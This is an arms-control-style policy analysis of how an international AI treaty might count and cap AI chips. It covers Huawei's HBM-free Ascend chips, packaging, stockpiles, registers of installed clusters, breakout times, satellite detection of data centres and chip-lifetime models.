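Counting HBM would miss AI chips that contain none, and Huawei makes one such chip, the Ascend 950PR, in large numbers. Epoch AI thinks the chip's 128 gigabytes of memory are probably close to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower kind common in phones and laptops. Huawei designed the chip for prefill, the stage in which a model reads a user's prompt before it starts to answer. Prefill requires a lot of calculation for each byte the chip fetches, so slow memory hinders it less than it hinders writing the answer. Training also processes long stretches of text at once, so such chips may be useful for training as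 well as for serving customers.

A quota on HBM would not cover the 750,000 of these chips that Huawei reportedly plans to ship in 2026, which are half of the 1.5 million AI chips that Epoch AI expects it to make. Each is about half as fast as an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, so they represent about 380,000 of Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents.

In September 2025, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues predicted in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report, that Huawei could not make a million Ascend chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. They knew Huawei could use slower memory but thought it unsuitable for leading models. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is half a million chips higher than their ceiling, and the 950PR more than accounts for the difference. An HBM quota would give every chip designer a reason to switch to slower memory, as scarcity led Huawei to do.

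The 950PR also weakens Scher and colleagues' test for telling AI chips from phone chips, because it has specialised circuits for AI arithmetic but no HBM. A treaty should therefore define an AI chip by what its logic can calculate. A definition of HBM would also be hard to keep up to date, because Huawei is developing its own HBM. It plans to disclose a design with twice as many data connections per unit area as the memory that Samsung and SK Hynix now mass-produce, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026).

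### Packaging outside TSMC

Counting packages was simple while TSMC did almost all of the work. Google has now reportedly chosen EMIB-T, an Intel packaging method, for a coming generation of its AI chip, the TPU (Shilov, 2026, *Intel's EMIB packaging gains traction*). A month later, *Google, MediaTek embrace advanced packaging diversification* (Liu, 2026) treated the decision as confirmed. EMIB-T connects dies through small silicon bridges and does the same job as TSMC's CoWoS, so a quota that named only CoWoS would leave out these chips.

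The treaty could avoid this by counting any package that contains an AI logic die, however it was packaged. Inspectors would then have more sites to visit, including the outside packaging firms that are expanding to take TSMC's overflow. The number of sites should stay manageable for a few years. 蘇 (2026) reports in *台積CoWoS-L產能吃緊 Intel EMIB-T能否搶走AI封裝訂單？* that the market research firm TrendForce expects the newest version of CoWoS to remain the main packaging method for AI chips until 2028.

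Packages are harder to count when the chips don't use HBM. HBM has to sit right beside the logic die, joined to it by thousands of fine connections that few plants can make. Slower memory can sit further away, as it appears to do in the 950PR. More plants may therefore be able to finish such a chip, and China has several large packaging companies, including JCET, Tongfu and Huatian. To count these packages reliably, inspectors would have to start at the logic factory and follow the dies.

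### Chinese dies and memory

SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, makes Huawei's newest AI dies on processes roughly equivalent to 5 to 7 nanometres. It passes each wafer several times through older lithography machines instead of using extreme ultraviolet ones. Epoch AI's logic figures cover only the 3- and 5-nanometre wafers sold by TSMC and its competitors at that level, so a treaty that copied this boundary could leave out much of China's production. A treaty that relied on ASML's sales of extreme ultraviolet machines would have the same gap.

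Even with the right boundary, a wafer quota would do little to restrain Huawei. Patel and colleagues estimated SMIC's capacity for 7-nanometre and better wafers at 45,000 a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, and thought that a small fraction of it could supply more than a million Ascend dies. Much of the rest makes phone chips, and Huawei could shift that capacity to AI chips without using more wafers.

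Memory limits China's output more tightly. CXMT, its largest memory maker, planned in October 2026 to begin limited production of HBM3E, the memory used in Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Popa relays a Reuters report that only 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's HBM3E works, against about 70 percent at SK Hynix. Counting wafers is therefore an unreliable way to measure memory output. If CXMT raised its yield from 25 to 70 percent, the same wafers would give 2.8 times as much usable memory. Inspectors would do better to count finished stacks that pass testing.

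Epoch AI estimates that CXMT and a smaller company, XMC, will make enough HBM in 2026 for about 240,000 of Huawei's chips. This may be too high, because Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, found in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. Huawei was nevertheless shipping chips with Huawei-branded HBM, and had not said who made it. Stan (2026), in *HBM smuggling*, reports that Huawei has also told some customers to find their own HBM. A treaty that measured Huawei's production by the memory Huawei bought would miss the chips made with HBM that customers supplied.

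### Huawei's stock of foreign parts

Components can sit in storage for years between the steps at which a treaty might count them. Huawei's AI chips in 2024 and 2025 depended on stockpiled components. Notebookcheck reports that a teardown of the Ascend 910C found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, and that TSMC replied that it had stopped making and selling those dies. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, says TSMC made the dies for shell companies acting for Huawei and that the shipments violated American export controls.

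Estimates of the number of dies differ. Government officials told the institute that Huawei had more than 2 million, enough for a million 910Cs at two dies each, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. Patel and colleagues estimate more than 2.9 million. The difference would make about 450,000 finished chips, more than half of what Huawei made in 2025.

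Chinese companies also stockpiled memory. Patel and colleagues estimate that these companies acquired 13 million stacks of HBM, including 11.4 million directly from Samsung. About 7 million came in December 2024, between the announcement of new American controls and the date by which sellers had to comply. At eight stacks per chip, 13 million would be enough for 1.6 million 910Cs.

Epoch AI has estimated how much of this memory Huawei still had at the start of 2026. It assumes 16 gigabytes a stack, an 80 percent share for Huawei, and an 80 percent packaging yield:

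| Step | Million gigabytes |
|---|---|
| 13 million stacks × 16 GB × 80 percent | 166 |
| Used in 300,000 Ascend 910Bs (64 GB each) and 610,000 910Cs (128 GB each), including failed packages | 122 |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 45 |

After further packaging losses, the remaining memory is enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs. This estimate depends heavily on the assumed yield. It rises to about 410,000 at a 90 percent yield, because Huawei would have used less memory for its earlier chips and would lose less on the next ones. Epoch AI adds enough memory for roughly 150,000 chips, which Huawei saved from its stock by using smuggled memory in 2025, but calls its smuggling figures highly speculative. It expects the foreign stockpile to run out during 2026.

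A treaty that counted dies or memory stacks when factories made them would miss any made before it took effect. If a cap on new dies had begun in January 2025, Huawei could have kept turning its existing TSMC dies into finished chips without using any of its quota. A cap on packages would have counted each of those chips when it was finished. Companies can stockpile packages too, and Nvidia reportedly held about 700,000 finished H200s at the end of 2025, but a cap on packages would already have counted those as production.

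Inspectors at the packaging step would have to test whether the chips they counted worked. Patel and colleagues report that distributors supplied buyers in China with non-working chips that had HBM attached. A simple count of packages would charge each of these chips against the quota, and a count of memory could record the same stack twice if someone removed it and attached it to a working chip.

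### One count or several

The Scher draft would require monitoring of the whole chip supply chain. Article VI, paragraph 1(b), covers the fabrication of HBM and logic chips, testing, packaging and assembly, as well as the sale, transfer and installation of each new chip. In their notes, Scher and colleagues suggest starting with HBM, logic dies and the later steps, along with key inputs such as extreme ultraviolet machines. The optional cap in paragraph 7 applies to "AI chips", a term the draft leaves to be defined in an annex. The draft therefore specifies which steps to monitor, but not the step at which a chip would count against a quota.

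Counting at only one step means that inspectors need access to fewer plants and manufacturers reveal less. Anyone who sees both the number of wafers started and the number of good dies can calculate yield, which is among a chipmaker's most closely guarded figures. But counting only at packaging could miss a chip without HBM if an ordinary packaging plant finished it, and counting only new dies would miss Huawei's old dies.

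If a treaty set binding quotas at every step, the parties would have to renegotiate several of them repeatedly, because new designs and better yields keep changing the right ratio between steps. For example, a treaty might allow 50 good dies and 200 memory stacks for every 25 packages. If designers then moved from 8 to 12 stacks per package, the memory quota would allow only 16 packages, and the unused dies would accumulate into a stockpile that could be used for breakout.

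The most workable arrangement is probably a single binding quota on finished packages, measured in H100-equivalents in an agreed number format, with compulsory reports of logic dies and memory. The parties would also declare their stocks of unpackaged dies and loose memory before the cap began. Inspectors could use the reports to check the package count, but they would have to allow for the delay between making a die and shipping the chip. In Epoch AI's model, logic wafers are finished about ten weeks before a chip ships and packaging is under way about eight weeks before, so some dies made in one year will count as chips in the next even if everyone reports honestly.

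If chips without HBM became a large part of world production, the parties would have a stronger case for moving the binding quota to logic dies. Every AI chip needs at least one logic die, and SMIC and TSMC could both report under the same rule. However, inspectors would then need to know the design on every advanced wafer, including the roughly 90 percent unrelated to AI. Companies such as Apple would have to accept treaty officials in the factories that make their phone chips.

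## Capping installed chips

A stock cap limits the AI chips that exist or are installed on a given date. It includes chips that a country already had when the treaty began, which the country could immediately use for forbidden work. The drawback is that inspectors have to find chips wherever their owners have put them, instead of watching a few factories.

### Totals, cluster limits and registers

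A treaty could cap each country's total, limit the size of clusters outside monitored sites, or make owners register their chips without limiting them. Suppose a country has 3 million H100-equivalents. A national cap of 2 million would force it to export or scrap a third of them. A cluster limit would let it keep all 3 million, as long as it opened every large site to inspectors. A registration rule would only require it to report which chips it has and where they are.

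Article V of the Scher draft gives each party 120 days to bring every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into facilities that it has declared to the treaty's technical body, and to submit a register of these clusters. The party must then update the register at least every 90 days. The register lists the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the links between them. A party must also give 14 days' notice before moving chips, even inside its own borders, and wait for approval. Owners keep their property. Scher and colleagues expect large data centres to stay where they are, while owners of small clusters may have to send their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

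A cluster is too large if it exceeds 16 H100s in either speed (in 16-bit arithmetic) or memory. The memory test matters for chips such as Nvidia's H20, a model for the Chinese market that has about 15 percent of an H100's speed but 96 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80. An owner could keep 106 H20s without monitoring if only speed counted, but the memory test lowers that to 13. A single server with eight of the newer B200s exceeds the limit, at about 18 H100-equivalents.

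Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared also limit cluster speed, with a ceiling that applies even to licensed sites. Andrea Miotti and colleagues would require a licence above 10^17 FLOP/s and ban clusters above 10^19, which are the speeds of about 100 and 10,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. Anthony Aguirre would set both levels ten times higher. Such a ceiling slows the largest training runs, but a country could still build any number of clusters just below it.

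### Why sixteen

A higher limit would leave more room for forbidden training. Scher and colleagues estimate that even 16 H100s could reach the draft's upper threshold in about two years. Few individuals own 16 H100s, and a few old games consoles would not exceed the limit, but a lower limit would affect more ordinary people.

Small clusters are also hard to find. Scher and colleagues think sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and sites with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. They say a limit of 16 chips would likely be challenging to enforce, but that the technical body might have to lower it to 8.

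Scher and colleagues' timetable is slower than their treaty text. In an appendix, authorities register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The smallest clusters follow in the second year, although Article V requires all clusters to be registered within 120 days. If the appendix is realistic, every party would be in breach by the fifth month. Staged deadlines in the treaty would remove the contradiction, but Scher and colleagues worry that such deadlines would give states more opportunity to hide chips.

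Governments have sometimes limited only what they could detect well enough. The 1963 test ban treaty did not ban underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. A chip limit set the same way would be near 10,000 H100-equivalents. That would be far too loose for the Scher draft, because an unmonitored cluster of 9,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in about three days.

### How fast a party could break out

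The main argument for a stock cap is that the chips a party already holds determine how fast it could break out. New chips take months to make and install, while a government that withdraws from the treaty can use those in its data centres the same day. The length of the training run is:

time = FLOP needed ÷ (chips × speed per chip × share of capacity used)

Nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would need. Take 10^27 FLOP, the level above which both Miotti and Aguirre would ban training, and H100s running at 40 percent of capacity in 16-bit arithmetic:

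| H100s available | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 29 days |
| 500,000 | 59 days |
| 100,000 | 293 days |
| 80,000 | 1 year |

Capping installed chips gives the other parties more time to respond, but the cap has to be very tight to give them much. Halving a stock of one million chips gives them one extra month. Getting a year would require cutting the stock by 92 percent. Few governments would give up that much of an industry's equipment unless they were already very frightened of AI.

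A tight cap on installed chips also depends on control of the factories. Suppose a country holds only 80,000 H100s but can make 400,000 a year and install them immediately. After it withdraws from the treaty, the run takes about five and a half months instead of a year. If the country started with a million chips, the same factories would hardly matter, because they would add only about 32,000 chips during the run. Better algorithms also shorten the delay. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly gain, and at that rate a year of progress would cut the one-year run on 80,000 chips to four months.

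To train a dangerous model, a defector needs researchers and data as well as chips, and the chips have to be linked closely enough to work on one job. If it already has such a model, it doesn't have to train one, and its stock of chips determines how many copies it can run.

The chips' location also affects how well other states can respond. Scher and colleagues want to gather chips at known sites partly because other states can watch those sites more easily and disable them if necessary, which may deter a government from trying to break out. However, chips scattered among hundreds of small owners are of little use for a large training run, and the draft would move many of them into big data centres that a defecting government could seize. The draft lets the technical body restrict the links between chips so that they can run existing models but not train new ones. A government that had expelled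 the inspectors could replace the cables, though this would take some time.

### Warships and warheads

Some well-known arms control treaties capped the stock of weapons each country could hold. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total tonnage of each party's battleships, battlecruisers and aircraft carriers. For battleships and battlecruisers together, the United States and the British Empire could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The parties agreed to measure a ship's tonnage when it was ready for sea but without fuel. They exchanged inventories, listed by name the ships they would scrap, and promised to notify each other of replacements. They had no inspectors and relied instead on battleships taking years to build in shipyards that foreigners could watch.

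The parties to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 scrapped dozens of large ships and then competed in cruisers. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons but not the number of cruisers, so navies built many at or near that size until Britain, the United States and Japan agreed to limit their total cruiser tonnage in 1930. Italy declared some of its cruisers legal although they exceeded the limit by more than 1,000 tons. Japan, which had resented its smaller share from the start, gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

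The 16-chip rule resembles the cruiser rule because it limits the size of each unmonitored cluster but not the number of clusters. Under the draft, owners may not link such clusters or use them for prohibited training, and parties should make "reasonable efforts" to monitor chip sales. Whether these measures are enough depends on how well training works across many small sites. A cap on each country's total chips would raise Japan's objection again, since a ratio based on present holdings would favour the United States.

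START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, limited each side to 1,600 deployed long-range missiles and bombers with 6,000 warheads. Satellites can't show how many warheads a missile carries, so the treaty assigned a warhead count to each missile type. A bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead however many bombs it could hold, and warheads in storage did not count. Both sides therefore kept more weapons than the official totals showed.

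A cap in H100-equivalents would need a fixed rating for each model of chip. If it covered only installed chips, a party could keep others in warehouses and install them after withdrawing from the treaty. START I had a similar gap because it left out stored warheads. The Scher draft avoids this by counting any large enough set of chips in one place as a cluster, even if no one has switched it on.

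START I had much stronger checks than the naval treaty. The two sides exchanged the coordinates and site diagrams of their strategic arms under a classified agreement, shared data from missile tests, and carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years. They also agreed not to keep intercontinental missiles at space-launch sites, where monitors might confuse them with space rockets. Both sides met the treaty's limits by the 2001 deadline. The secret exchange of locations is a useful precedent because a chip register would have to include military and intelligence data centres. Scher and colleagues would allow less intrusive checks at such sites, though they concede that other parties might see this as unfair.

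### Counting the world's chips

In the same July 2026 paper, Koopmanschap and Barten give a world total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. They say Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them and has identified facilities that house 15 percent of the total.

Two of these figures need correcting. The 20.2 million appears to be in H100-equivalents, not chips. Epoch AI's June 2026 analysis, *Largest AI Data Center*, gives that number of H100-equivalents for 31 March 2026, with 5.2 million of them, or 26 percent, at the sites in its database. The 15 percent seems to come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, published in November 2025, when the world total was about 15 million and the database covered only 13 large American sites.

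A count of chips can differ greatly from a count of H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* shows that 416,000 of Google's TPU v5e chips came to only 83,000 H100-equivalents in early 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, the chip company Broadcom shipped about 800,000 newer TPUs, which came to 2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI measures in 8-bit arithmetic, whereas the Scher draft uses 16-bit, so a party could not copy these totals straight into a treaty.

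Coverage of AI data centers has improved quickly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that its database covered an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power, at 86 sites, by 16 September 2026. The database now lists 99 sites with a combined capacity of 20.4 gigawatts.

| Date | Share of world AI computing power at identified sites | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | About 15 percent | 13 |
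| March 2026 | 26 percent | – |
| September 2026 | 44 percent | 86 |

"Untraced" chips are not necessarily hidden. Of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents without a named owner, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China, where it groups all buyers together. The other 3.36 million belong to owners it doesn't list separately, which it says include smaller cloud companies, national AI projects, businesses that run their own models, and research laboratories. CoreWeave, the largest of the smaller cloud companies, has 850 megawatts of active data centres, enough for roughly 600,000 to 850,000 H100s if it used no other chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for.

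They treat that million as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. This is too optimistic, because an investigator can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. In March 2026 at least 10 million H100-equivalents, half of the world total, belonged to named companies but were not at any site in Epoch AI's database. Most are probably in ordinary data centres that nobody has catalogued. But a government could run a secret project on chips owned by one of its best-known companies, and the ownership figures would not change.

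Smuggling makes the ownership figures even less reliable. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Epoch AI estimates smuggled chips separately, so its main figures may still include some of them under the buyer named on the invoice.

Nobody has published a total of installed chips for each country, which a national cap would need. Epoch AI's ownership data doesn't track where chips are, and its database of sites is incomplete. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that only three of the 60 largest AI data centres in July 2026 were in China. China may have few very large sites, or outsiders may know less about them. Researchers can measure some Chinese sites from outside. In November, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7 percent of the capacity of the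 world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

The total is also a count of deliveries, so it would differ from an inspector's count of working chips on the same day. It includes a chip once the manufacturer books the sale, which can be weeks or months before anyone installs it, and leaves out unsold chips in the manufacturer's warehouse.

Any such count soon goes out of date. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Its researcher Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter has grown more slowly since 2024, at about 2.5 times a year. At those two rates, the March total of 20.2 million would have grown to between 32 and 37 million by the end of September. Josh You also reports that Broadcom shipped 2 million in the third quarter, equal to a tenth of the March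 total. At such rates, a 90-day-old register would miss 20 to 25 percent of the chips in existence, so the draft's rule on advance notice of transfers would matter more than its quarterly updates.

### Which sites outsiders can find

Satellites can find large data centres much more reliably than small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten put the threshold at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, for sites that nobody is trying to hide. The main clue is cooling equipment. A site of that size needs large cooling towers or chillers, which look out of place on a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the equipment looks much like that of a hospital or hotel, and at 100, nothing distinctive is visible from outside.

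| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Visible by satellite if not concealed | Data centres of at least this power | When Scher and colleagues expect registration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Yes | – | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly | 335 to 1,325 | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Much less often | – | Day 10 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No | 10,000 to 30,000 | Day 100 |
| 16 | 0.016 MW | No | – | Year 2 |

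The data centre counts come from a 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, which Koopmanschap and Barten cite. They include data centres of every kind, most of which hold few or no AI chips, and Pilz and Heim thought the count above 10 megawatts was probably too low. The counts still show how the work of checking sites grows as the limit falls. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, so a body of similar size could cope with the sites above 10 megawatts. To check every site above 0.1 megawatts, it would have to rule out tens of thousands of buildings.

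The evidence for the 10-megawatt line is thin. It comes from one open study, in which the researcher Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program recognised every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below it, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are too few to establish where detection fails. The success rate also doesn't measure how many ordinary buildings the program would flag by mistake, which could be the bigger problem when searching a whole country. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort might reveal smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than any in the open literature.

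Epoch AI's success in finding sites is limited evidence that hidden ones could be found, because most of the owners had no reason to hide them. Its researchers learn of sites through company announcements, news reports, other databases, social media posts and satellite imagery, then use images and permits to estimate each site's size. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can fully rule out a state hiding a site even as large as 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal, and they describe this part of their analysis as very uncertain.

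For smaller sites, inspectors would depend on records and on what people tell them. Scher and colleagues rate inspections as very useful for clusters down to about 100 H100-equivalents. They rate interviews by domestic authorities just as highly, but interviews by foreign inspectors as only somewhat useful at any size. They rate sales records as very useful to domestic authorities only down to about 1,000 H100-equivalents. Domestic authorities can also compel owners to report, pay them to hand chips over, and run sting operations against smugglers. None of this helps if the government itself is hiding the chips, and foreign states would then have to rely mainly on their own intelligence and on whistleblowers.

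Small sites matter more if developers can train one large model across many of them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) assumes as a precaution that they can, with little loss of efficiency, and concludes that inspectors must cover small data centres as well as large ones. On that assumption, ten undeclared sites with 1,000 H100-equivalents each would be about as useful as one with 10,000, and much harder to find. If training across many sites remains inefficient, inspectors can focus mostly on large sites, where Scher and colleagues believe the vast majority of AI chips are.

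### The first inventory

The first count of installed chips is the hardest, because before a treaty no government has had to record where every chip went, and owners have thrown away broken chips without certifying their disposal. Suppose manufacturers' records show that 3 million H100-equivalents went to a country, but owners there declare only 2.7 million. The missing 300,000 could be scrap, unrecorded exports or a secret data centre. At 40 percent of their 16-bit capacity, 300,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in a little over three months, so a gap of 10 percent is too large for a rival to ignore.

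Nuclear inspectors have also found it hard to verify that a country has declared all its past production. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, but the International Atomic Energy Agency's analysis of samples suggested that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. When the agency asked to visit two more sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the non-proliferation treaty. South Africa cooperated and opened its records, but the agency still took about two years to satisfy itself that the declaration was complete. Chips leave no chemical trace of past production, but they have serial numbers, and a few companies sold most of them. Because AI chips are useful for only a few years, inspectors would not have to go back decades.

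Governments can start recording where chips are before they have a treaty. Scher and colleagues want authorities to know the location of every domestic cluster above 1,000 H100-equivalents by the time an agreement takes effect. In an early stage of their plan, the United States and China would exchange confidential figures each year on the location and capacity of their data centres. The exchange would not cap the number of chips, but it would let each side compare the other's declarations with its own intelligence while the stakes were still low. It would also help a government that intended to cheat, by showing it how much the other side already knew.

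Later counts are easier if the treaty also controls production. Inspectors can then start from the previous register, add the new chips they have followed from the factory, and subtract the chips they have seen destroyed. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that inspectors then need to search for hidden chips only when a party joins. A mistake in the first inventory persists but doesn't grow. If a country hides 300,000 H100-equivalents at the start, it has at most 300,000 hidden five years later, and fewer as they wear out.

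If production is not under control, the error in the inventory of installed chips grows each year. Suppose the world makes 20 million H100-equivalents annually and 2 percent of them go unrecorded. After three years, 1.2 million would be missing from the inventory even if the first count had been perfect, and inspectors would have to keep repeating their original search.

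## Chip lifetimes: how a production cap becomes a stock cap

Owners eventually retire their chips, so a cap on annual production also limits the number in service in the long run. The retirement rate determines how high that limit is and how long the stock takes to reach it, so any government that sets a production quota implicitly assumes how long chips last.

### Failure, obsolescence and depreciation

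Engineers, owners and accountants mean different things by a chip's lifetime. A chip fails physically when it stops working properly, though a technician can often repair it or the server around it. It becomes obsolete when newer chips do the same work so much more cheaply that its owner would rather use the space and electricity for them. Accountants depreciate a chip by spreading its price over the years its owner expects to use it, so a company that pays $30,000 for a chip and expects to use it for six years records a cost of $5,000 a year.

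The stock of chips falls only when someone permanently retires a chip. Failure, obsolescence and depreciation don't necessarily reduce it. A failed chip may be back in service a week later, and an obsolete one may be sold to a buyer in another country. A fully depreciated chip has no book value but computes as fast as before.

### The stock model

Let d be the share of the world's installed computing power that owners retire each year, and P the annual production, both measured in H100-equivalents:

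stock next year = stock this year × (1 − d) + P

The stock stops changing when retirements equal production, that is, when d × stock = P. It therefore settles at P ÷ d.

Suppose the world has 15 million H100-equivalents when a treaty freezes production at 10 million a year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total slightly above 15 million in January 2026, measured in 8-bit arithmetic. The stock has at least doubled since then, but doubling both the starting stock and production in this model doubles every result.

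If owners retire a fifth of the stock each year (d = 0.2), it grows to 22 million after one year, 27.6 million after two and about 38 million after five. It then approaches 50 million. To hold the stock at 15 million, the treaty would have to cut production to 3 million a year. If production stopped completely, half the stock would remain after about three years.

| d | Average life | Stock after 5 years, P = 10 million | Long-run stock, P = 10 million | Production that holds 15 million | Time to lose half with no production |
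|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 years | 49.8 million | 100 million | 1.5 million | 6.6 years |
| 0.2 | 5 years | 38.5 million | 50 million | 3 million | 3.1 years |
| 0.3 | 3.3 years | 30.3 million | 33.3 million | 4.5 million | 1.9 years |

An error in d matters more the longer the treaty lasts. The highest stock in the table is about 1.6 times the lowest after five years, but three times the lowest in the long run. The stock can take decades to approach its long-run level. At d = 0.1, it needs about 22 years to close 90 percent of the gap between 15 million and 100 million.

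### If every chip lasted exactly five years

A constant retirement rate applies equally to new and old chips, so a fifth of last month's chips would leave service within a year. In practice, owners mostly retire old chips. The opposite assumption is that every chip lasts exactly five years. Both assumptions give the same long-run stock, five years' production, but the stock reaches that level by very different paths because most of the world's chips are new.

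Epoch AI estimates that the stock has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which would make about 70 percent of it less than a year old. The table starts from 15 million H100-equivalents with that mix of ages and shows the stock in millions. "Constant" means d = 0.2, and "fixed" means a life of exactly five years.

| Years after the cap | No production: constant | No production: fixed | 3 million a year: constant | 3 million a year: fixed | 10 million a year: constant | 10 million a year: fixed |
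|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 14.9 | 15.0 | 17.9 | 22.0 | 24.9 |
| 2 | 9.6 | 14.6 | 15.0 | 20.6 | 27.6 | 34.6 |
| 3 | 7.7 | 13.6 | 15.0 | 22.6 | 32.1 | 43.6 |
| 4 | 6.1 | 10.5 | 15.0 | 22.5 | 35.7 | 50.5 |
| 5 | 4.9 | 0 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 38.5 | 50.0 |

If every chip lasts the same fixed time, a complete halt in production removes less than a tenth of the stock in the first three years and nearly all the rest in the next two. A production quota of 3 million chips a year, which should hold the stock at 15 million, lets it rise by half before it falls back.

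The reality is probably between these cases. In an analysis of Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI assumed that chips last five years on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years, so about two-thirds last between 3.5 and 6.5 years. On that assumption, about 11 million of the 15 million would remain after three years without production. If governments capped production after a boom, the stock would therefore probably fall little in the first few years.

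### How often chips fail

The best evidence on physical failure comes from large machines whose operators kept records. The Titan supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory had 18,688 Nvidia chips, which ran for an average of about 2.8 years before failing. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, bases its depreciation rate of 0.3 a year on this average lifetime, although one divided by 2.8 is closer to 0.36. Replacement chips the laboratory installed in 2017 lasted much longer, so the early failures may partly reflect a weak batch.

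Meta's records suggest a much lower failure rate for H100s. While training Llama 3.1 on 16,384 of them, the company had 268 chip-related failures in 54 days, or about one failure per chip every nine years. Epoch AI chose its five-year average as a midpoint between the Titan and Meta results. It treats both results as lower bounds on lifespan, because a chip that fails doesn't always need replacing.

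A hardware failure does not always retire a chip. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware faults, cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month. Counting every failure as a retirement would imply, implausibly, that IBM loses 22 to 46 percent of its equipment each year. Many of the faults needed repair by the vendor, so a chip can be out of use for some time and still belong in the stock.

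Operators also keep spares. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) projects that larger systems would need 5 to 20 percent extra capacity, based on two and a half years of error records from a system with A40, A100 and H100 chips. At 20 percent, a stock of 15 million chips would include 2.5 million spares, which a defecting government could also use.

### What owners do with old chips

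Many big commercial data centres plan to replace their chips about every three years, according to *DumpsterCluster* (2026), but much of the old equipment goes to new owners. The paper presents a system built to run language models on second-hand V100s, an Nvidia chip from 2018, and its title gives their price as $60 each. A treaty that counted a V100 as retired when its owner sold it would miss its later use.

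Public laboratories may keep chips even longer. Operators of the French supercomputer Jean Zay run chips intensively for five to six years, then use them for lighter work for several more, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026). The study spreads the emissions from making the chips over ten years. Jean Zay is one state-funded machine, so it shows only that a ten-year life is possible. Epoch AI thinks a typical AI chip lasts three to six years, which corresponds to a d of roughly 0.17 to 0.33.

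Prices in 2026 suggest that owners have little reason to retire chips early. In an older analysis, Epoch AI assumed that Nvidia chip prices fall by 30 percent a year, because A100s and H100s seemed to sell for about half their original price two years after release. At that rate, a four-year-old chip would be worth 24 percent of its original price. But Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines* reports that the H100 has kept nearly 80 percent of its value. Epoch AI also reports that hourly rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, probably because of demand from OpenAI and Anthropic.

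### The dispute over depreciation

Large cloud companies have generally lengthened the useful lives they assume for servers in their accounts. Microsoft went from four years to six in 2022, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, did the same in 2023. Meta adopted five and a half years for most of its servers in 2025. But Amazon cut the assumed life of some AI hardware from six years to five that year because technology was developing faster.

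Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the 2008 American housing collapse, thinks these depreciation periods are too long. Spreading a chip's cost over more years raises reported profits in the early ones. Fortune (2025) reports his estimate that big technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Analysts at Alpine Macro, a research firm, replied that such fears were overstated, partly because software advances that come with new chips can also help older ones.

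Blockworks cites a newer estimate by the analyst Azeem Azhar that AI computing outside China earned $25 billion in revenue in the first quarter of 2026, against $21 billion of recorded depreciation. These figures don't show how long the chips will last, because the $21 billion depends on the companies' own assumptions about chip lifetimes. If they assumed an average of six years and the true average were four, depreciation would be about $32 billion, more than the revenue.

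The high prices of 2026 count against Burry's view for now. Even if he is right about profits, a company that corrects its accounts doesn't remove any chips from its data centres, so a treaty shouldn't take d from company accounts.

The companies' accounts could still be useful in negotiations. Companies that want a larger replacement quota would have a reason to tell governments that chips wear out in three years, and negotiators could point out that the same companies report a lifetime of five or six years to their shareholders.

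### Why growth hides retirements

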